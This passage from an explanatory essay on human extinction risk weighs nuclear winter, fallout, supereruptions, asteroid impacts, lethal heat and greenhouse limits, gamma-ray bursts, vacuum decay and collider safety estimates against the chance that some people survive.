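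Shi and colleagues also included damage from ultraviolet light. Hot soot in the stratosphere speeds up the destruction of ozone, which normally blocks much of this light. Mills and colleagues expect ozone losses of 20 to 50 per cent over populated areas even after a regional war. The soot blocks some of the ultraviolet light at first, so the damage to crops could be worst after the sky has begun to clear. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses similar simulations to estimate extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Skin cancer usually kills people late in life, and clothing and shade help prevent it, so it is a much smaller threat to the last survivors than hunger.

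### Where food would still grow

If a nuclear war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, the United States, Russia and China would each lose about 99 per cent of their food calories in the second year. India, which is not attacked in this scenario, would keep about a third of its food calories.

Australia does best among the large countries, because wheat would supply almost half of its calories once trade stopped, and in the model, cooler weather either raises Australian wheat yields or reduces them only a little. This result depends heavily on how one model treats wheat. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries, and Boyd and Wilson found that Australia, New Zealand and Iceland could probably all feed themselves.

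New Zealand might have to feed itself without any trade, even with Australia. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* assumes this and looks for a mix of hardy crops that could feed the country. It leaves out food waiting for export, so New Zealanders would start with somewhat more than it assumes. Xia and colleagues expect refugees from Asia and elsewhere to reach both Australia and New Zealand, which could strain supplies and cause fighting. This could make the famine much worse, but it would be unlikely to kill everyone in both countries.

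### Whether fallout could kill everyone

Nuclear explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout, according to *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026), Stanford University's announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon. Famine and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions.

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, checks whether fallout could kill everyone if somebody tried to make it do so. He supposes that the world has 14,000 one-megaton warheads and that all of them explode at ground level, which produces the most fallout. Each would contaminate about 8,000 square kilometres with more than 100 rads an hour, enough to kill most people without shelter:

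14,000 × 8,000 km² = 112 million km²

Ladish's calculation is much less reassuring than he thought, because he compares the fallout area with 510 million square kilometres of land, which is actually the area of the whole globe, including the sea. Land covers only about 149 million square kilometres, so the fallout could cover three-quarters of it if no patches overlapped and none fell in the sea.

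But his assumptions are extreme. He says the average warhead is probably closer to 100 kilotons, a tenth of a megaton. If the contaminated area shrank in proportion, the roughly 12,500 warheads that ÓhÉigeartaigh counts would contaminate about 10 million square kilometres, or 7 per cent of the Earth's land. Military planners also prefer to explode warheads in the air over cities because this destroys more buildings, and these airbursts leave little deadly fallout on the ground.

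Fallout also fades quickly. By a common rule of thumb, the radiation drops to a tenth each time the time since the explosion increases sevenfold. A place receiving 100 rads an hour one hour after the explosion would receive about 0.1 rads an hour after two weeks. Ladish thinks people could build an adequate shelter in a day or two with a shovel and some boards.

The Exeter simulation of a smaller war gives a rough idea of the radiation danger in distant countries. About 40 per cent of the long-lived fallout landed in the Southern Hemisphere, but Rambler reports that people far from the war received at most 0.9 millisieverts, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year.

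Ladish acknowledges that a much larger arsenal would be more worrying. The world had over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. At one megaton each, that many warheads could in principle contaminate 560 million square kilometres, more than the Earth's surface, although winds would still leave gaps.

### Scouras and Starr on nuclear extinction

Scouras (2019) concludes in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that nuclear war is a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one, and sees "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the earth". He recalls earlier fears that came to nothing. In 1942, physicists on the American bomb project wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, then calculated that this was virtually impossible. After the war, people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, as it does in Nevil Shute's novel *On the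 Beach*. In the 1970s they feared the loss of the ozone layer, and later nuclear winter.

This history is a good reason to be wary of claims that nuclear war would end the species, but it cannot show that people would survive a nuclear winter. On that point, Scouras mainly says that few scientists seem to consider nuclear winter an extinction threat. He uses "existential" to mean extinction, and accepts that a war could set civilisation back centuries.

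Steven Starr, a scientist with Physicians for Social Responsibility, is much more pessimistic in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*. He expects up to 180 million tonnes of soot. In the main farming regions of North America and Eurasia, temperatures would fall below freezing every day for one to three years, and there would probably be no growing season for a decade or longer. He doubts that the few people left could live in a radioactive, poisoned environment, though he calls extinction debatable.

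Starr's argument is weakest where he generalises from the northern farmlands to the whole world. By his own figures, the smoke would block up to 70 per cent of sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere but only 35 per cent in the Southern. On Ladish's reading of the 2007 study that Starr relies on, some farming would still be possible near the equator, where temperatures would fall by about 5°C.

People survived the last ice age, which was about 5°C colder than today on average. This is only partly reassuring about nuclear winter, because the ice age set in over thousands of years and left large herds to hunt, while a nuclear winter would arrive within weeks.

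Starr has better support for his claim that other harms would accompany the cold. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could lead to failures of food, water and power supplies far from any explosion. People who have never relied on such systems would suffer less from these failures.

Ladish reports that Luke Oman, a co-author of the 2007 study, put the chance that its worst case would cause human extinction at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. This is one scientist's opinion, but he helped produce the severe forecast, so he was unlikely to be understating the cold.

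### Supereruptions

A supereruption or an asteroid impact could stop conventional farming much as a nuclear winter would, according to *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a study of whether people could safely eat food made from leaves. A supereruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Smaller eruptions have already caused famines. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, harvests failed as far away as New England, where farmers sold animals they could not feed and people ate fish they had disliked before.

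Volcanic droplets mostly reflect sunlight instead of absorbing it, so they do not rise as soot does, and most fall out within a few years. A supereruption would release far more sulphur than Tambora did, but the cooling would not grow in proportion, because crowded droplets merge into larger ones that fall faster.

People have survived at least two supereruptions, one at Toba, which probably reduced human numbers much less than researchers once thought, and one at Taupo in New Zealand about 25,000 years ago. They did so without grain stores or any idea of what had happened. This is better evidence about human survival than we have for nuclear winter, which nobody has experienced. But another supereruption at Taupo would devastate New Zealand, one of the countries where people are most likely to survive a nuclear war.

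### A ten-kilometre asteroid

The asteroid that hit what is now Mexico 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres across. According to CISAC's announcement, the impact wiped out about 75 per cent of known species, and its environmental effects were physically similar to those of nuclear war but more extreme. In many simulations, plants had too little light to grow anywhere for months, and perhaps for more than a year. If that happened again, Australia and India would lose their harvests along with everyone else, and the plankton that feed most sea life would suffer too.

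Salotti argues that some people would survive a repeat. Toby Ord accepts that people might survive but considers extinction a serious possibility.

The fossil record gives each of them some support. Small mammals, birds, turtles and crocodiles survived, and many of them could live on seeds, insects or dead matter, or go a long time without eating. But hardly any land animals heavier than about 25 kilograms survived, apart from some relatives of crocodiles. Humans are well above that weight, but unlike the dinosaurs, they can store food, make fires and wear warm clothes.

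People might also have time to prepare. Astronomers think they have found nearly all the asteroids of this size that come near the Earth, so they would probably see one years before it struck. They might see a comet only months ahead. With enough notice, even a small country could store food for some of its people, which makes Salotti's view more plausible for an asteroid. Stored food would not help against an impact large enough to boil the oceans.

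### Stored food and the sea

Humanity can survive a temporary darkness if even a very small number of people can feed themselves without normal harvests until it ends. At 1,911 kilocalories a day, a person needs about 200 kilograms of wheat a year. Five thousand people could therefore get enough calories for ten years from roughly 10,000 tonnes, less than a typical grain ship carries.

The world's stores are far larger than that. If they would feed 8.3 billion people for six months, they would feed 415 million for ten years, provided the food did not spoil. People would probably lose most of it to waste and fighting, but humanity would die out only if no group anywhere kept enough or found another source of food in time.

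The sea is the most obvious other source of food. Water holds a lot of heat, so the ocean cools much less than the land. In the 150-million-tonne scenario, the growth of the plankton at the base of the marine food chain falls by 37 per cent, while crop calories fall by around 90 per cent. Wild sea fish supply only about 0.5 per cent of humanity's calories, but in 2010 that was enough to feed about 50 million people. Half that catch would still feed about 25 million. Fishing communities would need boats that work without imported fuel, and they could not live on fish alone indefinitely, but they would have food that did not depend on crops.

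*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, using foods that people could produce despite the cold and dark. Whether people could make enough of these foods would depend partly on how much industry and trade survived. With industry and trade intact, the foods might save billions of people. Without them, fishers and people with full grain stores would still have the best chance of surviving until crops grew again.

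Stored food helps much less if something keeps replacing the particles. Continental basalt flows are vast outpourings of lava that can continue for thousands of years, so they could keep the sky dim long after the stores ran out. People would then have to live on whatever they could grow or catch in the weaker light.

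## Whether heat could make the whole Earth uninhabitable

The sky would clear within years of a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, but a large release of carbon dioxide would keep the Earth hot for thousands of years. No store of food would last that long. Survivors would have to live and farm wherever it was still cool enough, so heat alone could end the species only if it became unbearable everywhere.

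### The body's limit

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to get rid of it. In hot weather the body does this mainly by sweating, which works less well in humid air. Researchers therefore use the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a ventilated thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb. Evaporation cools this thermometer well below the air temperature in dry air, but not at all at 100 per cent humidity.

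Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, proposed that people cannot survive long periods above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. The body's core stays near 37°C, and the skin has to be cooler, normally 35°C or less, for heat to flow outward. If the wet-bulb temperature is higher than the skin temperature, sweating cannot remove heat, and the core temperature climbs towards 42 or 43°C, which is lethal.

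The 35°C wet-bulb limit applies to someone resting naked in the shade, soaked with water, in a gale. Heat kills many people well below that limit. According to *The existential risk space of climate change*, people died in the European heat wave of 2003 at wet-bulb temperatures under 28°C.

*Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 34 each swallowed a small temperature sensor, then walked slowly or cycled lightly while the room became hotter or more humid, according to Penn State's *Humans can't endure temperatures and humidities as high as previously thought*. Their bodies stopped keeping a steady temperature at a wet-bulb temperature of 30 to 31°C in humid heat and 25 to 28°C in dry heat.

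That experiment measured when the body starts to overheat, which can be hours before death. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues, 2023) instead calculated the heat and humidity that would raise core body temperature to 43°C within six hours. For young adults resting in the shade, the wet-bulb limit was about 34°C in very humid air and 25.8°C at 10 per cent humidity, because people cannot sweat fast enough in very hot, dry air. For people over 65 in the same dry air, it was 21.9°C. The study also found that people may survive heat in which they cannot safely do any work, which matters to survivors who have to grow food by hand.

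Other experiments seem to give conflicting evidence about the lower limits. The University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* describes a study in which 12 volunteers spent up to nine hours at 42°C and 57 per cent humidity. Their core temperatures kept rising, and many could not finish. Popular Science's *The world is heating up. How much can our bodies handle?* reports that the study confirmed a limit of 26 to 31°C. But 42°C at that humidity is a wet-bulb temperature of about 34°C, so the long exposure is better evidence for a limit just under 35°C than for one near 31°C.

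In *Critical Environmental Limits*, a 2025 preprint, 36 young adults did office work for eight hours in five conditions that earlier methods had predicted would be too hot. The wet-bulb temperatures were roughly 28 to 32°C, and everyone's core temperature stayed fairly steady. In *Humidity Ramp Protocols Systematically Underestimate Human Heat Tolerance Limits*, Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that the usual test, in which researchers raise the humidity in steps, makes people seem less tolerant of heat than they are. In *Core temperature-dependent leukocyte and neutrophil responses during prolonged heat exposure*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) kept seated volunteers at 32 or 33°C for eight hours. At 34 or 35°C, some exposures lasted only 2.8 hours.

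These results conflict less than they seem to. Healthy young people who sit still can apparently get through a working day at 32°C, but many cannot at 34°C, and people who move about start to overheat sooner. No experiment can test the temperature at which people die, and models give different estimates of it. Lu and Romps (2023), in *Is a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C the correct threshold for human survivability?*, calculate that people cannot maintain a healthy core temperature at 35°C, but that the limit of survival is higher. Three of the four models of body heat compared in *HomoTherm* put that limit above 37°C.

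### How much land would become unsafe

Sherwood and Huber used weather records from 1999 to 2008 to find the highest wet-bulb temperature that each place reached in a year. The most common yearly peak was 26 to 27°C, and nowhere passed 31°C. In their climate simulations, these peaks rose by only 0.75°C for every 1°C of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the poles. A place therefore reaches the 35°C limit when global warming is about:

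(35 − present yearly peak) / 0.75

| Present yearly peak (wet-bulb) | Global warming at which it reaches 35°C |
|---|---|
| 30°C, among the highest today | About 7°C |
| 26.5°C, the most common | About 11°C |
| 23°C | 16°C |
| 20°C | 20°C |

The first two rows agree with Sherwood and Huber, who expect small unsafe zones to appear at about 7°C of warming and to spread over the places where most people now live at 11 to 12°C. They expect habitable land to shrink by nearly half at 10°C. They measure warming from a decade that was already almost 1°C hotter than pre-industrial times, so each figure would be nearly 1°C higher on the usual pre-industrial baseline.

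For the last two rows, I extended their rule to cooler places. These rows understate the risk from heat in the far north, because it warms faster than average.

In a simulation equivalent to about 10°C of warming, Siberia had higher heat peaks than anywhere in the tropics today. Such heat would make summer farm work dangerous, but people could probably survive it at rest. High ground would also stay safer. Outside the far north and south, most places with yearly heat peaks under 26°C are more than 650 metres above sea level.

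In later climate models, the first dangerous events occur with less warming. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that the Persian Gulf and South Asia occasionally reach 35°C in these models after only 3 to 4°C of warming. If the true limit is 31°C, every figure in the table falls by about 5°C.

Many more people are at risk under the lower limit. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (2023) projects that parts of the Middle East and the Indus valley would briefly exceed it at 1.5°C of warming, and that the American Midwest would become a hotspot at 3°C. According to Penn State's *Climate-driven extreme heat may make parts of Earth too hot for humans*, regions with about 4 billion people would exceed it for many hours a year at 2°C. At 4°C, the Yemeni port of Al Hudaydah would exceed it on more than 300 days a year.

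People can survive such hours if they cool down soon enough. Sherwood and Huber doubt that air conditioning could protect most of humanity, because billions of people could not afford it and a power cut could be fatal. A cave or deep cellar stays close to the average annual temperature, so it could protect a small group during a heat wave even without electricity. But nobody could tend crops while sheltering there, so a village might manage this for a week each summer but hardly for 300 days.

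### How hot the Earth could become

The eventual warming from carbon dioxide is roughly the number of times its concentration doubles multiplied by the climate sensitivity, which is the warming from each doubling. Sherwood and Huber cite an estimate that burning all available fossil fuels could produce 2.75 doublings by 2300, raising the concentration to about 1,900 parts per million (ppm). It was 280 ppm before industrialization and is roughly 430 ppm today.

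ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for climate sensitivity. In that range, burning all fossil fuels would warm the Earth by 7 to 11°C. Sherwood and Huber reached 12°C by using a sensitivity of 4.5°C. They also cited an estimate that gave a 5 per cent chance of a sensitivity above 7.1°C, which would mean nearly 20°C of warming. Newer evidence makes a sensitivity that high much less likely.

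The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects far less warming this century, about 2.8°C under current policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carry out their pledges. Temperatures could keep rising after 2100 if emissions continued, and the climate could respond more strongly than expected. But even twice the projected warming would be less than the 7°C at which Sherwood and Huber expect heat to start making some places unsafe every year.

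Thawing ground could add to the warming. Frozen soils in the north hold roughly 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon, about twice as much as the atmosphere. The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated that each degree of warming would release 3 to 41 billion tonnes of it as carbon dioxide by 2100. At the top of that range, 4°C of warming would release 164 billion tonnes, enough to add about a quarter of a degree. Thawing would continue for centuries, and some of the carbon would escape as methane, which traps more heat than carbon dioxide. Even so, thawing ground seems more likely to add to a large warming than to cause one by itself.

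### If the clouds broke up

A loss of low cloud could warm the Earth much more. Stratocumulus clouds cover about a fifth of the low-latitude oceans and reflect sunlight. They last because their tops radiate heat upward, which cools the air there. The cooled air sinks, and moist air rises from the sea to replace it. More carbon dioxide and water vapour above the clouds weaken this cooling.

In 2019, Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated one patch of subtropical ocean in enough detail to follow these air movements. The cloud sheet broke up when carbon dioxide reached between 1,200 and 1,300 ppm, and its loss added about 8°C of global warming to what the gas had already caused. The clouds did not return until carbon dioxide had fallen well below that level.

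At 1,300 ppm, carbon dioxide alone would eventually cause 5.5 to 9°C of warming, bringing the total to about 14 to 17°C. By Sherwood and Huber's rule, places where the yearly peak is now above about 22 to 24°C would then pass the 35°C limit. Most of the land where people now live would be unsafe, though some cooler highlands would not.

This result is hard to check with global climate models, because the air movements that sustain the clouds are much smaller than the models' grid squares. The detailed simulation covered only one small region and used simple assumptions about the rest of the planet. In a 2020 study, Schneider and colleagues tested whether dimming the sunlight would save the clouds. The clouds still broke up, but only above 1,700 ppm of carbon dioxide, and the extra warming was about 5°C. The threshold therefore depends on other conditions as well as carbon dioxide. If carbon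 dioxide kept rising by 3 ppm a year, it would take almost 300 years to reach 1,300 ppm.

### Moist and runaway greenhouses

Two changes more extreme than these could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. In one, called a moist greenhouse, the surface is so hot that large amounts of water vapour reach the upper atmosphere. Sunlight splits the vapour, the hydrogen escapes into space, and over a very long time the oceans disappear, though people would die of heat long before then.

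A hot, wet atmosphere can send only a limited amount of heat into space, however hot the ground becomes. If the Earth absorbed more sunlight than this limit, it would keep heating until the oceans had evaporated completely, which is called a runaway greenhouse. Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated in 2013 that the limit is 282 watts per square metre. The Earth now absorbs about 240.

The brightening Sun will eventually make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Jérémy Leconte and colleagues calculated in 2013 that about 10 per cent more sunlight would be enough, and the Sun will be that much brighter in roughly a billion years. That is much sooner than the five billion years that Baum and colleagues allow for a society confined to the Earth.

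Carbon dioxide is much less likely to cause a runaway greenhouse. Goldblatt and colleagues thought it could in theory, but that human emissions would probably be too small. Ramses Ramirez and colleagues took this result to mean that a runaway would require a concentration about 100 times today's, more than 20 times what burning all fossil fuels would produce. In their own model, carbon dioxide could not cause a runaway on the present Earth at all.

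A moist greenhouse is harder to dismiss. In 2016, Max Popp and colleagues simulated a planet covered by ocean and found that its climate became unstable at 1,520 ppm of carbon dioxide. Changes in its clouds then pushed the average sea surface temperature to about 57°C. If the Earth behaved like this, burning all fossil fuels could make it uninhabitable everywhere. But the simulation left out land and simplified the ocean, and the Earth's history makes such a low threshold very doubtful.

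Someone could also deliberately warm the Earth with greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, a danger that RAND has examined. The limited supply of fossil fuels would not cap that warming.

### What lived through past heat

Around 50 million years ago, in the Eocene, carbon dioxide probably reached about 1,600 ppm, and the Sun was only about half a per cent dimmer than today. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, estimates that parts of the Eocene were 8 to 12°C warmer than more recent times. The Earth kept its oceans, and mammals, including early primates, lived through the heat.

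Sherwood and Huber estimate that the highest wet-bulb temperatures in this hot period reached about 36°C, while the most common yearly peak was 32 to 33°C. Most places would have been bearable for mammals, especially those with body temperatures near 39°C. Many kinds of large mammal weighed about a tenth as much as in later, cooler periods. Smaller bodies lose heat more easily, which could explain the difference, but so could a change in food.

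Schneider and colleagues suggest that cloud break-up may have contributed to past hothouse climates. If it did, mammals have already survived it.

An earlier hot period was also bearable for large animals. In the climate simulations in *The body temperature of Tyrannosaurus rex*, the wet-bulb temperature near the end of the dinosaurs' time never exceeds 35°C.

The early Triassic, about 250 million years ago, is a more worrying case. The chemistry of fossil teeth suggests that tropical seas reached nearly 40°C after warming of around 10°C. Large land animals seem to have become scarce near the equator, though they survived closer to the poles. This followed the worst known mass extinction, so the survivors faced many hardships besides heat.

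Present warming is much faster than most of these changes, so plants and animals have less time to move or adapt. But humans can walk to a cooler region within a lifetime and take seeds with them.

### The argument over *Climate Endgame*

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, which they called "dangerously unexplored" (quoted in ÓhÉigeartaigh). They did not predict human extinction, but proposed studying how warming might lead to mass extinctions, how it might kill people directly and through famine or conflict, and how societies might fail under the strain. About 30 million people then lived in places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C. They noted that the number could reach 2 billion by 2070 under high emissions and rapid population growth.

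Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that extreme warming had not been neglected, because climate researchers had relied heavily on high-emissions scenarios that no longer looked plausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that moderate emissions could still have extreme results if the climate is very sensitive, and that many studies of high emissions did not examine the effects on societies.

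Burgess and colleagues are right that thousands of papers on a very hot world do not make such a world likely. But few of those papers examine whether people would survive in it, so Kemp and colleagues have a point when they call for research on that question.

Toby Ord and William MacAskill conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. MacAskill relies on research by John Halstead, who examined how much fossil fuel people might burn and how hot the Earth could get as a result. Ord estimates about a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. His estimate includes outcomes other than extinction.

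With 15°C of warming, food production could collapse across much of the world because it would be too hot for farmers to work, even if MacAskill is right that the heat would not kill crops in most regions. By Sherwood and Huber's rule, most inhabited places would pass the 35°C limit in an ordinary year, and people would have to stop working in the fields well before that.

### Room for thousands

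A collapse of that kind could kill billions of people without making the Earth uninhabitable. Rodriguez cites an estimate that the whole planet could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers. If only 1 per cent of the land stayed habitable and was about as productive as average, that land could support 100,000 of them, which is more than even the highest estimates of the number needed to continue the species.

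The remaining land might be much worse than average. Soils in the far north are often thin or waterlogged, and winter there is dark however warm it becomes. Migrants from hotter countries might also fight over that land. But people who already lived in Siberia or the high Andes would not have to move, and because the heat would build up over decades or centuries, they would have time to change what they grew.

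On present evidence, only a moist or runaway greenhouse would leave nowhere for people to live. Extreme warming short of that could still make extinction more likely by removing places where people could survive other disasters. Many small islands and most uncontacted peoples are in the tropics, where heat would become dangerous early. If those communities were gone and ecological collapse had destroyed food supplies, an engineered disease would have fewer isolated groups left to reach.

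## Hazards that leave nowhere to survive

A runaway greenhouse is one of the few hazards that would leave no habitable place on Earth. Others would boil the oceans, change the laws that hold atoms together, or consume every living thing. For all of these, the conditional extinction probability is close to one, so the chance of extinction is almost the same as the chance of the event, and refuges hardly change it.

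### Impacts that boil the oceans

Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, calculated what it would take to kill everything on a planet like the Earth. Their test case was the tardigrade, a tiny animal that can survive a few minutes at 150°C. They concluded that anything able to kill every tardigrade would also have to heat the oceans to boiling point. Warming all the seawater on the Earth by 100°C takes:

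1.35 × 10²¹ kg × 4,184 J per kg per °C × 100°C ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶ J

An asteroid would need a mass of about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kilograms to deliver this much energy. At a typical asteroid's density, it would be about 120 kilometres across and have about 1,600 times the mass of a ten-kilometre asteroid.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that all the energy goes into the water and leaves out the heat needed to turn boiling water into steam. That takes more than five times as much heat as bringing the water to a boil. With that included, the asteroid would have to be at least 220 kilometres across. Norman Sleep and colleagues, who studied impacts on the early Earth in 1989, estimated that boiling the oceans away would take an asteroid several hundred kilometres across.

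An asteroid much smaller than 120 kilometres across would still kill everyone. One 60 kilometres across would carry about an eighth as much energy. If all of that energy went into the sea, it would boil away about the top 70 metres and produce steam with about five times the mass of the present atmosphere. The minimum size certain to kill everyone is therefore between 10 kilometres, which some people might survive, and 120 kilometres.

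Nothing that large is heading for the Earth. Sloan and colleagues count 19 known asteroids massive enough to heat the oceans to boiling, including Vesta and Pallas, but these orbit far away, mostly between Mars and Jupiter. The largest near-Earth asteroid, Ganymed, is about 35 kilometres across, and its path does not currently cross the Earth's. The comet Bernardinelli–Bernstein, about 120 kilometres across, will stay farther out than Saturn even at its closest approach to the Sun in 2031.

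Sloan and colleagues estimate that asteroids able to boil the oceans strike less than once in 100,000 billion years, which is a chance of about 1 in a trillion per century. Elsewhere they give a total for all causes that is a hundred times lower, so the higher rate is the more cautious one to use. Smaller asteroids that could still kill everyone must strike more often than ocean-boiling ones, but less often than ten-kilometre ones, which arrive roughly once in 100 million years.

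### Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts

Sloan and colleagues estimate that a supernova would have to be within about 0.13 light years to boil the oceans. The nearest star other than the Sun is 4.2 light years away, and a supernova at that distance would warm the oceans by only about 0.1°C. A gamma-ray burst concentrates its energy into narrow beams, so it could boil the oceans from 45 light years away, but the chance of one that close pointing at the Earth is about 3 in 10 billion per billion years.

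More distant explosions are a greater danger because they can damage the ozone layer. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a supernova or gamma-ray burst close enough to do serious damage happens every 250 to 500 million years. Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability*, describe the damage from a burst in stages. The flash usually lasts from seconds to about a minute, so it hits only the side of the Earth facing the burst. On that side, a metre or so of water stops nearly all of it, and the ground shields even better.

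The gamma rays also split nitrogen molecules high in the air. The nitrogen atoms combine with oxygen to form nitric oxide, which destroys ozone, and winds spread the damage around the world. A burst that delivered 100 kilojoules per square metre would remove about 91 per cent of the ozone, which would take roughly a decade to recover. Sade and colleagues expect such a burst to cause a mass extinction, and they cite a 50 per cent chance of at least one in 500 million years, or about 1 in 700 million a year.

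Their study is about the survival of our distant ancestors, many of whom lived in water or came out only at night. People today could shelter just as well, and ordinary window glass blocks most of the ultraviolet light that burns skin. Food would be the main problem, because crops and plankton would get far more ultraviolet light and up to 10 per cent less visible light. Farmers with greenhouses might still grow enough for a few thousand people. A burst of this size could end humanity, but it would leave places where people could survive, unlike an impact that boiled the oceans.

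### What vacuum decay would be

The properties of empty space could, in theory, change. The Higgs field, which gives electrons and quarks their mass, has the same value everywhere, even where there is no matter. Its energy depends on that value, as a ball's height depends on where it sits in a landscape, and the field now sits in a valley. The vacuum is stable if there is no deeper valley, but if there is one beyond a ridge, the vacuum is metastable. It can then last a very long time, but the field may eventually pass through the ridge by quantum tunneling.

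For very large values of the field, φ, the energy is roughly:

V(φ) ≈ λφ⁴ / 4

λ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself, and changes with the energy scale. The top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, lowers λ. If λ becomes negative, a deeper valley can exist. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), λ becomes negative near 10¹⁰ GeV in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. That is about 700,000 times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator.

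Whether λ becomes negative depends on the top quark's exact mass. According to the same review, the vacuum is completely stable only if this mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives a measured value of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, which is too close to the limit to rule out stability. Other ways of measuring the mass give stronger evidence for a metastable vacuum, but physicists disagree about how to interpret the results.

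Decay would begin in a tiny bubble where the field had tunnelled to its lower-energy state. Making the bubble's wall takes energy, while changing the space inside releases it. In a simple model, a bubble of radius R has a total energy of:

4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

Here σ is the wall's energy per unit area, and ε is the energy released per unit volume. A very small bubble collapses. A bubble with a radius of 3σ/ε has a total energy of zero, so it can form without an outside source of energy, and it releases more energy as it grows. Its wall would soon move at almost the speed of light. Particles inside would have different masses, and atoms like ours could not exist. Nobody would see the wall coming, and it would reach a settlement on Mars within minutes of reaching the Earth.

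### How long the vacuum should last

Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017), in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, calculate that the vacuum should last about 10¹⁶¹ years. They are 95 per cent confident that it will last more than 10⁶⁵ years. The range is wide because small changes in the top quark's mass, or in the strength of the force that binds quarks, greatly change the result. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

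If the chance of vacuum decay were the same every year, a lifetime of 10⁶⁵ years would mean a risk of about 1 in 10⁶³ per century. But the lifetime estimate assumes that the Standard Model holds at energies about a million billion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider can reach. Unknown particles could make the vacuum completely stable or shorten its life. The chance that physicists have missed something important is far greater than 1 in 10⁶³, so the calculation cannot by itself establish a risk that low. Astronomical evidence gives a much weaker limit on the risk, but that limit depends less on the theory being complete.

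### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York State, some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth by triggering vacuum decay, making a black hole that swallowed the planet, or creating a strangelet. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

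The best-known reason to think colliders won't trigger vacuum decay comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that strike planets and each other at very high speeds. Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that cosmic rays had already collided many times with more energy than any collider could produce. If such collisions could trigger vacuum decay, a bubble would probably have reached us by now.

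Strangelets are harder to rule out this way, because a collider might produce them under different conditions. The main evidence is that the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays. Suppose the Moon has had N times as many relevant collisions as the collider will produce, and that the collider has a small chance p of causing a catastrophe. Then:

P(Moon survives) = e^(−Np)

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines a safety study of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) by Robert Jaffe and colleagues, which used the Moon's survival under cosmic rays to limit the risk. On the study's most cautious assumptions, the Moon has been through about 100,000 times as many comparable collisions as RHIC would produce in ten years. If ten years of running RHIC had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the Moon would still have had a 37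 per cent chance of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence against a risk of that size. Less cautious assumptions lowered the upper limit on the risk to 2 in 100 billion. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the number of observed supernovae instead and got a limit of 2 in 100 million.

### How small a risk has to be

The CERN group called its limit of 2 in 100 million "safe and stringent". Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, replies that multiplying that chance by the 6 billion people then alive gives 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the other study gives 60,000 expected deaths. He doubts that anyone would have allowed the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

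He compares these limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of killing about five people below 1 in a million. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a yearly limit of roughly 1 in 10¹⁵. If humanity could otherwise last another billion years at about its present size, extinction would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting them lowers the limit to 1 in 10²².

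Kent accepts that the real risk may be zero. The astronomical evidence sets only an upper limit on it, and physicists have good theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist. Jaffe and colleagues consider those reasons sufficient, though they withdrew their claim that the weaker limits leave a comfortable margin. Kent's criticism is therefore strongest against people who relied on the limits alone.

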